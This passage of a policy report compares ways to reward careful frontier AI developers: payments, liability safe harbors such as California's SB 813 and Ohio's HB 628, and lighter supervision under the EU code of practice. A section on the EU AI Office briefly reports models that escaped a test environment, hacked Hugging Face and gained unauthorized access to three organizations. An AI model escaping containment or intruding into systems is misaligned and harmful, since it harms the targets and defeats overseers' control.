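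Failing a careful company weakens the incentive as much as passing a careless one. If the careful company's chance of passing (a) were 70% and the careless company's (q) were 10%, the gap would still be 60 points and the reward would still have to be $200 million. But the careless company would collect only $20 million on average instead of $70 million. An auditor whose certificates earn companies a reward should therefore lean towards strictness when the evidence is unclear. If failing brings a fine instead, the auditor should lean towards leniency, because a false failure makes a careful company pay.

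These probabilities are hard to measure, but the payer could estimate them by giving auditors some systems with known flaws and counting how many they pass, and by asking a second auditor to repeat some of the audits. The compliance cost is harder to find out, because companies have a reason to exaggerate it. The payer could start with a modest reward and raise it until companies join, although some might then wait for a better offer.

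The cost of complying also differs between companies. If two companies face the same checks, a reward of $200 million overpays the one that can comply for $60 million and has no effect on the one that would have to spend $300 million. The payer could set a different reward for each company, but only if it knew their costs.

### Count what rivals gain from speed

Business lost to faster rivals may be the largest part of the compliance cost. In the example, the $120 million might consist of $40 million for tests and safeguards and $80 million in profits lost while the company delays a release. If its rivals also wait, customers have fewer alternatives, and the company might lose only $20 million in profits. That would reduce its total cost to $60 million and the reward it needs from $200 million to $100 million.

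The first companies to join face the most competition from careless rivals, so they need a larger reward. A scheme could pay more at first and announce in advance that the rate will fall once most rivals have joined.

The reward must be much larger if the delay could decide who wins the race. Suppose a dominant position is worth $100 billion, and waiting also reduces a company's chance of winning it by five percentage points. This adds $5 billion to the company's cost, and the reward it needs rises to about $8.5 billion a year. Few governments would pay several AI companies that much. With so much at stake, it makes more sense to have every company wait, or to give careful companies a benefit that makes up for the lost time.

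### Paying everyone or fining a few

A payer has to give a reward each time a company complies, while a regulator has to impose a fine only when a company fails. The difference matters most when a scheme is successful. Here are the average totals for six developers, with a reward or fine of $200 million and the same checks as before:

| Careful developers, out of six | Rewards paid | Fines collected |
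|---|---|---|
| 1 | $540 million | $660 million |
| 3 | $780 million | $420 million |
| 6 | $1,140 million | $60 million |

If all six companies are careful, the reward scheme costs over a billion dollars a year, while the only fines fall on careful companies that auditors misjudge. Rewards are fewer than fines only when less than a quarter of the companies comply. That threshold would be half if the audits were perfect, but it is lower here because some careless companies also collect rewards.

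The payer also needs enough money for the most expensive outcome. A fund that expects to pay four companies but might have to pay six needs $1.2 billion, or companies will doubt its promise to pay.

In *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (2010), Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest explain that a threat that works can be used again against someone else, whereas a promised reward has to be paid once a party complies. A regulator with the staff for one major case could therefore get six companies to comply, if each knew when its turn would come and complied to avoid being sued. This works only if the companies can't coordinate, and six developers that meet regularly through an industry association might well agree to defy the regulator together.

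Rewards can also attract more companies into the race. With a reward of $200 million, a careful company keeps $70 million on average after its costs, and a careless one expects the same amount from false passes, so both are better off than without the scheme. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually made the race more dangerous. Because rewards can attract entrants, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest cite the economist Donald Wittman's rule of thumb to reward activities that benefit others and penalize those that harm them, though frontier AI does both.

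An entry fee can recover the extra $70 million. Each company would pay $70 million to apply and receive $200 million if it passed. A careful company would break even and a careless one would gain nothing on average, so a slightly lower fee and a slightly stricter audit would attract only careful companies. But many startups couldn't pay the fee, and whoever pays the reward would have more reason to cheat applicants if it also kept their fees.

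### When rewards are still the better tool

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, think penalties are better in simple settings, where lawmakers know what compliance costs and require roughly the same of everyone. They think rewards can be better in two situations.

One reason to choose a reward over a penalty is that lawmakers don't know what to expect from each person. Governments don't fine people for failing to compose good songs, because they can't tell who is able to, but they do use copyright to reward those who succeed. Much safety research is similar. A regulator can reasonably require every frontier developer to guard its model weights, but it can't tell which company will find a reliable way to detect deception in a model. A fine for not finding one would punish companies that had done their best.

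The other case for a reward is when a few people have to bear much more of the burden than the rest. This is why governments pay the owners of land they need for a highway. If a regulator wanted the leading developer to hold back a model while the rest of the industry prepared its defenses against cyberattacks, that company would bear most of the burden of protecting everyone. Anthropic took on such a burden voluntarily when it delayed its Mythos-class models.

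Rewards also give careful companies a reason to show auditors their evidence, whereas fines give careless companies a reason to hide it. This is an advantage in frontier AI, where companies hold most of the evidence. But whoever pays the rewards can save money by quietly checking fewer companies than promised, so they should commit to an audit schedule in advance.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares fines and subsidies in a market where one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Fines and audits increase safety spending without extra public money, but they cut profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies increase safety and profits, but they require funding.

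A subsidy also has to reach the right company. If the businesses already pay for some safety training, subsidizing the supplier adds no safety overall, because the businesses cut back their own training in response. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it is most useful for ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice.

A government can combine the two tools. If every company that fails the check pays a fine F, the condition becomes

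(a − q) × (R + F) ≥ C

In the example, a fine of $100 million would halve the reward needed, from $200 million to $100 million. But this works only if companies can't escape the fine by staying out of the scheme. If the scheme were voluntary, a careful company would expect to lose $30 million by joining with those amounts, so it would stay out, and so would a careless one. The fine therefore has to be part of a minimum standard that the law imposes on every developer. Rewards can then pay for work beyond that standard, or for burdens that fall on only a few companies.

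Even a reward large enough to work may not be worth paying. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders $20 billion, and the safeguards in the example reduce its yearly chance from 3% to 2%. They prevent $200 million of expected harm a year at a real cost of $120 million, so society gains. Anything the payer spends beyond that $120 million is mostly a transfer to the company, though raising the money through taxes also has costs. If the same safeguards prevented only $50 million of harm, a reward of $200 million would still persuade the company to adopt them, but society would be worse off. Bova likewise advises against very generous incentives, except where the harm to others is large.

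## Offer protection from lawsuits

A government that can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on rewards can instead offer developers protection from lawsuits, which costs it very little. Most of the cost falls on people injured by AI systems, who lose some of their right to compensation. The protection also reduces the legal risk that already makes companies careful, so a badly designed scheme could leave the public less safe than no scheme at all.

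### How liability makes companies careful

In California, anyone who injures another person through negligence, meaning a lack of ordinary care, generally has to pay for the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that this rule compensates victims and gives companies a financial reason to prevent injuries.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents injuries that would cost the victims $40 million. If the victims would recover all their losses in court, the developer saves $30 million by installing the safeguard. If they would recover only a tenth, the developer avoids $4 million in damages and has no financial reason to install the safeguard.

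A safe harbor rewards certified developers with relief from the threat of lawsuits. A careful developer should win a negligence case anyway, but perhaps only after paying lawyers for years and persuading a jury. With a safe harbor, it knows in advance what it has to do to be protected.

The protection can take several forms:

| Protection | What the injured person can still do | What it is worth to the developer |
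|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing against the developer, for the harms it covers | The most, since many cases would end before a trial |
| Affirmative defense based on a certificate | Win only if an exception applies, such as intentional harm | Almost as much as immunity, once the developer proves it held the certificate |
| Rebuttable presumption | Win with enough evidence against the developer | Anything from very little to nearly as much as immunity |
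| Cap on damages | Sue as before, but collect only up to the cap | Little in ordinary cases, but a great deal after a disaster |

An affirmative defense is a reason the defendant is not liable, which the defendant has to prove. It is close to immunity only if the proof is easy, for example if a certificate is enough.

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the developer was careless. A rebuttable presumption that the developer was careful therefore adds little protection unless the law also demands stronger evidence than usual to overcome it.

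A cap on damages is a poor fit for frontier AI because it weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents, though not the incentive to prevent small ones.

### A proposal for private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) is the best-known version of the idea for AI. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. He accepts that a developer should be liable if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, but he objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses a model to hurt someone else.

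Ball thinks AI will become as basic a technology as the telephone, and nobody can sue a phone company because a swindler used the phone. Courts also ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and he argues that almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He imagines someone selling spring water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should pay for everything the apes do afterwards.

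Ball also has practical objections. Injured people have a reason to sue whichever company has the most money. If a business caused harm with Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would be the easiest target however little it had contributed. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money awarded reaches the victims. One bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

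He would replace this kind of liability with a voluntary system:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. The bodies have to be technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. A developer that opts in chooses one of these bodies, which audits it once a year.
3. While the developer is certified, nobody can sue it for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
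4. The developer loses this protection if its conduct is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body finds that it is not complying.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the license of one that neglects its work. Every developer which that body certified then loses its protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. If a lax certifier's license depends on how all its clients behave, a careful developer has good reason to go elsewhere. Ball wants several certifiers to compete to find cheaper and better ways to check AI systems.

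The comparison with phone companies is weaker than it looks. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to manipulation among the tasks that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for. These safeguards are largely meant to prevent misuse, yet under his proposal a certified developer that was merely careless about them would owe nothing to the victims of that misuse. The certifier's standards would have to replace all the pressure that lawsuits would otherwise put on developers to be careful.

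Revoking a certifier's license could also be too drastic to use. There are only a few frontier developers, so one decision might strip half of them of protection, including some that had done nothing wrong. Those companies would lobby hard against it. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct.

### How California's bill lost its legal shield

By March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney had rewritten California's SB 813 as a bill on AI, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The state's attorney general would approve private certifiers, an early version of IVOs. If an AI system injured someone or damaged property while certified, the certification would be an affirmative defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

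This shield was much broader than Ball's. It covered a developer's own carelessness as well as misuse by others, and it protected businesses and individuals that used the system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called it "near total immunity". In one of the committee's examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. The bill's only penalty was that the certifier could lose its approval.

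Supporters included a group of academics and AI experts from civil society. They argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate, but that independent experts could keep standards up to date while still answering to the government. They also expected legal clarity to encourage companies to comply.

The committee's analysts doubted that companies would stay careful after certification. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or do more than the certifier required. A business using the system might avoid investigating its dangers, because it would be hard to prove the business caused harm on purpose if it had never looked for problems. Certifiers competing for clients would also be tempted to lower their standards.

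The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out that if a certifier's standards were good, a company could already use its compliance as evidence of care in court. The shield would matter most when the standards were poor, and victims would then lose cases they deserved to win. This is a strong objection, but it leaves out what a careful company spends defending a case it eventually wins.

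Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to be licensed as a certifier itself, so it was a poor judge of how strict the licensing should be. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified, and that it was one of them. The bill would also have let certifiers audit their own independence. The conflict was milder than if a company had sponsored the bill, because Fathom is a nonprofit and says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

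Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, also opposed the bill, even though their members stood to gain from the shield. They complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and they wanted industry to have a role in the certifying bodies. The shield was evidently not valuable enough to outweigh these concerns. This is weaker evidence about frontier developers, since the groups also represent many companies that don't build frontier models.

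McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption, for developers only. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 1 version, under which courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Under the wording McNerney had accepted, an injured person could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it. This offered developers little protection, because a person suing for negligence needs such evidence anyway.

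By January 2026, legislators had also removed the presumption, and the bill now proposed a state commission on AI standards. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version in which the commission still had seven members. Legislators later removed the commission too, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on September 9, 2026.

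The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is all that remains of the original shield, and a developer could probably have shown the court that it had an audit without the law. The clause applies whether or not the developer passed the audit, so an injured person might be able to use a damaging audit against the developer.

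SB 813 may slightly disadvantage companies that skip verification. BSA, a software industry association, warned that people might come to expect an audit by a state-approved independent verification organization even where other checks would suit the risk better. Failing to meet a standard can't by itself make a company liable under SB 813, but a lawyer could still argue that a company was careless partly because it turned down an audit its rivals accepted.

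OpenAI supported the final bill and a companion measure that sets up a register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). At least one frontier developer was therefore willing to back the system without protection from lawsuits, though the system is voluntary and OpenAI's support doesn't commit it to taking part.

### What verification earns in Connecticut and Ohio

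Connecticut's HB 5222, which legislators passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot program with up to five IVOs. Companies that pass verification get a seal of approval and, in Fathom's words, "evidentiary support" if a private person sues them. A company can use its verification to help defend itself, but it can still lose the case.

In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), the Connecticut business association CBIA criticized the pilot in an earlier bill, SB 5, whose terms the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes as substantially similar. CBIA complained that the program offers no true safe harbor. Evidence of verification also doesn't count when the attorney general or a state agency takes action against a company. CBIA wants verification to "offer real value" to participants, as a reward must.

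The pilot could at least show how many companies will accept verification in return for a seal and modest help in court. Researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate it and recommend whether to make it permanent. If few companies join, the researchers will have trouble telling whether the reward was too small or the audits too burdensome, unless they also ask the companies that stayed out.

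Ohio's HB 628 would offer far more protection. Courts would presume that a developer or user of a verified AI system was not liable for an injury if it arose from a risk that the independent verification organization (IVO) had checked (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 628*). The bill was before an Ohio House committee in March 2026, when Fathom testified in favor of it (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*, 2026).

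To overcome this presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The evidence would have to show that the company's misconduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a sufficiently direct one. It would also have to show one of these kinds of misconduct:

- acting intentionally, willfully or recklessly
- misleading the IVO to obtain verification
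- breaking a promise to the IVO or a condition of the verification
- failing to tell the IVO about newly identified risks or known weaknesses in the safeguards
- ignoring a correction that the IVO had ordered

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a company that made a foolish mistake without breaking any of these rules would win, even if the victim could prove the mistake beyond doubt. California's presumption of May 2025 had the same name, but ordinary evidence of carelessness would have overcome it. It also concerned only whether the developer had been careful, whereas Ohio's is a presumption against liability itself and could therefore protect a company even under laws that make it pay however careful it was.

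### When a shield makes developers more careful

Protection from lawsuits is worth no more to a developer than those lawsuits would cost. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects HB 628 to affect very few civil cases in the near term because the technology is so new. Ball thinks some liability almost certainly applies to frontier developers already, but courts have yet to settle how much. A developer that fears one ruinous verdict might do a lot to qualify for protection, while one that expects victims to have trouble proving their cases would do almost nothing.

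A simple calculation shows how a shield changes the incentive for care. Let M be the damages a careless company expects to pay each year, and m the smaller amount a careful one expects to pay. Without a shield, being careful is worth its cost, C, if

M − m ≥ C

Now suppose a certificate gives full immunity. As before, a careful company gets the certificate with probability a and a careless one with probability q. Each then pays damages only if it fails the check, so the condition becomes

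(1 − q) × M − (1 − a) × m ≥ C

The shield raises the benefit of being careful only if a × m is greater than q × M, or

a/q > M/m

The left side measures how well auditors distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and the right side measures how well courts do. Immunity therefore makes companies more careful only if auditors judge care better than courts do.

The table uses invented damages, and takes the compliance cost ($120 million a year) and pass rates (95% and 35%) from the earlier example.

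| Damages a careless company expects | Damages a careful company expects | Benefit of care without a shield | Benefit of care with full immunity | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $20 million | $10 million | $18.5 million | None, because care still costs too much |
| $300 million | $200 million | $100 million | $185 million | The company becomes careful |
| $150 million | $20 million | $130 million | $96.5 million | The company becomes careless |

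In the first row, liability is too small for relief from it to matter. In the second, courts make careful companies pay almost as often as careless ones, which is roughly what Ball fears, and immunity helps. In the third, courts were already doing a good job, and immunity reduces the benefit of care. A stricter audit would solve this problem. If only 5% of careless companies passed, the benefit of care with immunity would rise to $141.5 million.

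Much of the disagreement over safe harbors is therefore about whether courts or auditors are better at judging AI developers. Neither has much of a record of doing this yet. Courts examine a case after the harm has occurred and can order a company to hand over its internal documents. But Ball notes that most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so a judge or jury rarely examines the facts.

The calculation treats care as a one-time decision, but developers make new decisions after every audit. A developer with full immunity saves no damages by installing the safeguard that costs $10 million and prevents injuries worth $40 million, so it has no financial reason to install it unless the certifier requires it or customers notice. The calculation also leaves out legal fees, which make a shield more attractive to both careful and careless companies.

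### Ways to keep some of the threat

Ohio's bill limits its shield to the risks that an IVO has checked. If an IVO verified a chatbot's protection against fraud and the chatbot then encouraged someone to commit suicide, the ordinary rules would apply. This limit is worth copying in any safe harbor, because it leaves companies responsible for dangers that no auditor has examined.

Exceptions for misconduct are harder to get right. Several of Ohio's exceptions depend on what the company knew, so a company might protect itself by not looking for problems. The bill partly deals with this by requiring IVOs to set rules for continuous monitoring. But an injured person would still have to prove the misconduct. The company would hold most of the evidence, so it would be fairer to make the company prove that it had kept its promises to the IVO.

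The threat of losing a certificate is also weaker than it seems. In Ohio's bill and the March 2025 version of SB 813, protection depended on whether the system was certified when the injury occurred. If a certified model caused a disaster and the state shut down the certifier a month later, the developer would still be protected from lawsuits over the disaster. A law could remove this protection retroactively when the certifier had been negligent, but developers would then value the protection less.

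Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all. This suits frontier AI better than a cap on damages, which would limit what developers owe for the largest disasters and so weaken their reason to prevent them. Someone would have to estimate the damage before a lawsuit could begin, and Ball would have a neutral third party do this. Liability would still deter developers only up to the amount they could afford to pay, which is one reason to consider compulsory insurance.

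These limits don't help people whose injuries the shield covers, but a compensation fund could. Ball notes that the American program for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half in ordinary lawsuits, though his own proposal has no such fund. If developers paid $100 million a year through the courts, victims would receive about $50 million. A fund as efficient as the vaccine program could pay victims the same amount for about $59 million.

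Certified developers would save $41 million, and victims as a group would lose nothing. Each developer would still have a reason to prevent harm if its contribution rose with the harm its models caused. The saving might be smaller in practice, because it is often harder to show that an AI system caused an injury than that a vaccine did, and the fund would have to pay investigators.

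## Offer lighter supervision

A regulator can also reward careful developers by supervising them less. It might open fewer inquiries into certified companies, accept a certificate in place of some paperwork, or be more lenient with a company that has tried in good faith to comply. Injured people give up less than they would under a safe harbor, because they can still sue. But the regulator will also find fewer problems if it checks less often.

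### What it is worth to avoid an inquiry

The reward is worth the fall in a developer's chance of facing an inquiry, multiplied by the cost of that inquiry. As an invented example, suppose an inquiry costs a developer $20 million in legal fees, staff time and extra tests. If a certificate cuts the yearly chance of an inquiry from 60% to 20%, it is worth 0.4 × $20 million, or $8 million a year.

That would easily pay for a $1 million audit, but it is far less than the $120 million compliance cost in the earlier example. The reward grows if an inquiry might delay a release. A 10% chance of a delay that costs $500 million would raise the average cost of an inquiry to $70 million and the value of the certificate to $28 million.

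This works only if the regulator inspects companies without a certificate more often than those with one. If companies without a certificate also faced only a 20% chance of an inquiry, earning one would not lower their risk. If the regulator never opened inquiries, even a complete exemption would be worthless.

Careless companies lose more from an inquiry, so they gain more from avoiding one. Suppose an inquiry costs every company $20 million, and a careless company also pays an average of $100 million in penalties. The table compares three policies toward ten companies, half of which hold certificates. It shows how much a company saves on inquiries and penalties by being careful, before paying for the care. As before, a careful company gets the certificate 95% of the time.

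| Yearly chance of an inquiry | Inquiries a year | Saving from care if 35% of careless companies pass | Saving from care if 5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for everyone | 4 | $40 million | $40 million |
| 20% if certified, 40% if not | 3 | $35.4 million | $42.6 million |
| 20% if certified, 60% if not | 4 | $50.8 million | $65.2 million |

In the second row, the regulator does less work. If the certifier is lenient, companies have less reason to be careful than they had without the scheme. In the third row, the regulator does as much work as before but moves it from certified to uncertified companies, which makes care more profitable even when the certifier is lenient. A regulator that offers lighter supervision should therefore commit to spending the time it saves on uncertified companies.

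### What the EU offers companies that sign its code

The main example in AI is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2025, those duties have applied to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, whether or not they sign the code. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

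According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signers get less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued alongside the code give the details:

| | Companies that sign | Companies that don't |
|---|---|---|
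| Showing compliance | They follow the code | They find another adequate way, report their measures and explain how these satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Focus of supervision | Whether they follow the code | Whether their own measures satisfy the law |
| Requests for information and access to models | No set limit | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
| Gaps soon after signing | The regulator presumes good faith and helps to close them | No such presumption |
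| Fines | The Commission may reduce them for commitments the company has carried out | No such credit |

Much of this is discretionary. Companies that don't sign "may" face more requests, and the Commission "may" reduce a signer's fine, so companies can't easily estimate how much these benefits are worth. Signing also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Companies will get that presumption only by following formal European standards, which are meant to replace the code eventually.

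The early leniency was also worth less than it sounds, because the Commission could not enforce these duties against anyone until August 2, 2026. During the first year, it could not have fined even a company that refused to sign.

A reduced fine is worth most to companies that expect to break the law. The guidelines limit this problem by giving credit only for commitments that a company has implemented, so signing one should not be enough to earn credit.

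### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-one companies on the Commission's latest list signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. This is sensible, because a company gets the benefit only for the chapters it has accepted. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba or the other major Chinese developers.

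Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said Meta refused to sign because of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", PPC Land reported. If he was right about the extra measures, signing would have required Meta to do more than the law does, in return for lighter supervision of uncertain value. Meta may also have hoped that a public refusal would press the EU to relax its rules. Either way, the offer was too small to persuade one of the largest developers to sign.

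A signature doesn't show whether a developer is careful or careless. Anthropic, which earned the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, signed the safety chapter, but so did Mistral and xAI, which got failing grades. To join, a company only has to submit a form signed by a senior executive, and it can withdraw at any time. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names. Eight small companies have since disappeared from it and one has been added.

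A careless company can sign as easily as a careful one, so even a large reward for signing alone would not change anyone's conduct. The code can make companies more careful only if the regulator finds out which signers are keeping their commitments and withdraws the benefits from the rest.

The Commission may be reluctant to do that. One critic told Tech Policy Press in 2025 that it had a strong incentive to collect signatures because it needed the code to succeed. The critic said the Commission was offering signers a place on a list of "good guys" and making targets of companies that refused. A regulator that wants to advertise a long list of signers has a reason to overlook their failures.

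### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can now demand information, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, the Commission can take a model off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $30 billion could face a fine of up to $900 million. Companies also risk fines if they refuse access to a model or give misleading answers, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

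The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

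In its safety requests, the Commission asked developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored their models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission did not send safety requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). KIberblick reported that a spokesperson told Agence Europe the requests had gone mainly to companies without such informal contact.

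This shows that the Commission makes fewer formal demands of companies that cooperate, but not that it treats signers better than other companies. Cooperative companies and signers probably overlap, since signers meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. But a company can talk to the office without signing, and the Commission has not disclosed who received the safety requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta or DeepSeek got more of them than Google did. For copyright, Virkkunen said the Commission used a different test, writing to companies that had failed to publish a required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

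Signing the code did not protect companies from scrutiny after an incident. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both developers had signed the whole code and were in close contact with the Commission. The AI Office still sent them requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. In November, the Commission was pressing both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

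A good scheme should work this way, relieving developers of routine checks until there is a specific reason for concern. It is less clear what the Commission can do with the answers. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

Signing also has no effect on supervision under other laws. xAI had signed the safety chapter, but in January 2026 the Commission still opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexually explicit images made with xAI's Grok. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as Help Net Security notes in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

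### Whether the threat of inspection is credible

The unit with the new powers had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the number at 38. By the autumn the unit had about 40, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Times found that a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

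Forty people can read a lot of documents, but they can't thoroughly test every new model from a dozen developers. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and the office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist to support its testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing two of the most advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The office can also use complaints and tips from whistleblowers to decide where to look.

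Formal action is meant to be the exception. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. In September, a Commission spokesperson warned that it could recall models. Two months later, campaigners and researchers were still urging EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. In their open letter, which Uuk also describes, they complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

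Suppose that the 40 staff can carry out two full evaluations a year and that ten developers are equally likely to face one, so each has a 20% chance. At $20 million an evaluation, even a complete exemption would save each signer only $4 million a year. If half of the developers signed and the office concentrated on the other five, their chance would rise to 40% and the exemption would be worth $8 million, but nobody would be checking the signers. With so few evaluations, the office can't create a large reward without leaving some companies almost unsupervised. More staff would allow both a larger reward and better supervision.

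The Commission could also help companies judge the value of the reward by publishing how many requests and evaluations they face each year, with separate figures for signers and non-signers. It wouldn't have to name any company. If the figures were the same, companies would know that signing gained them little, and the Commission would know what to fix.

### Workplaces that earn an exemption from inspection

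The United States has offered lighter supervision to employers for much longer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. An employer applies on behalf of a workplace, and OSHA sends a team to examine the workplace's safety system and interview workers. If the workplace qualifies, OSHA exempts it from routine inspections. OSHA still investigates deaths, serious accidents and complaints, and returns every few years to decide whether the workplace should stay in the program.

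OSHA says that injury rates at member workplaces are about 50% below their industry averages. But workplaces generally need below-average injury rates to reach the program's highest level. For example, an industry might have five equally large workplaces with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 injuries a year for every 100 workers, an average of 3. If the program admitted only workplaces below that average, its members would be the two with rates of 1 and 2. Their average would be 1.5, half the industry's, even if the program hadn't prevented any injuries.

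The program may still make workplaces safer. Some employers improve their safety systems to qualify, and the comparison with industry averages can't show how much of the gap comes from those improvements. A better study would track injury rates before and after workplaces joined, and compare them with rates at similar workplaces that applied but narrowly missed qualifying. It would also need an independent count of injuries, because a manager whose workplace could lose membership over a high rate has a reason to discourage workers from reporting them.

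The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the program in 2009. The program had grown from 1,039 workplaces to 2,174 in five years, but OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only qualified workplaces took part. Some stayed in although they no longer met the standard. When a worker died at a member workplace, OSHA was supposed to review whether the workplace still belonged in the program, but its files often did not show what it had done. OSHA had also set no goals or measures for judging the program. It had commissioned a study of the program's effects, but the GAO found the study unreliable because its design was flawed and its response rate was low.

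Exempting a workplace can also lead to more injuries, because inspections themselves prevent them. In *Science* in 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported that injuries fell by about 9% at workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection, compared with similar workplaces it had not picked. Random selection makes this much better evidence than OSHA's comparison. An exemption therefore has to produce enough extra care, or free inspectors for enough useful work elsewhere, to make up for the inspections it removes.

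### Which checks a regulator can safely drop

Workplace injuries are common, so if a member becomes careless, its injury rate will probably rise within a year or two and OSHA will notice. The AI Office would get no such warning of rare disasters, so exempting a company from routine checks is much riskier where they are the main concern.

Duplicate paperwork is the safest thing for a regulator to give up. If an independent audit already describes a developer's security, the regulator can accept that description instead of demanding its own version, and the public loses nothing. The EU similarly excuses signers from explaining how a different set of measures satisfies the law. Giving up access to models and records is riskier, because the regulator needs that access to check whether the paperwork is true.

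A regulator can also do fewer full inspections, but it should keep some random ones, even for companies with excellent records. In the example, certified companies still faced a 20% chance of an inquiry. Over five years, a company would have about a 67% chance of at least one, which gives it a reason to stay careful that a complete exemption would remove.

The regulator could supervise a new signer normally until it has checked that the signer kept its commitments, and only then relax supervision. If something happens that would trigger a new audit, the regulator should resume normal supervision until it has checked the signer again. The staff who recruit members should not also decide whether to expel them, so that nobody has to choose between increasing membership and inspecting honestly.

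## Offer tax credits and government contracts

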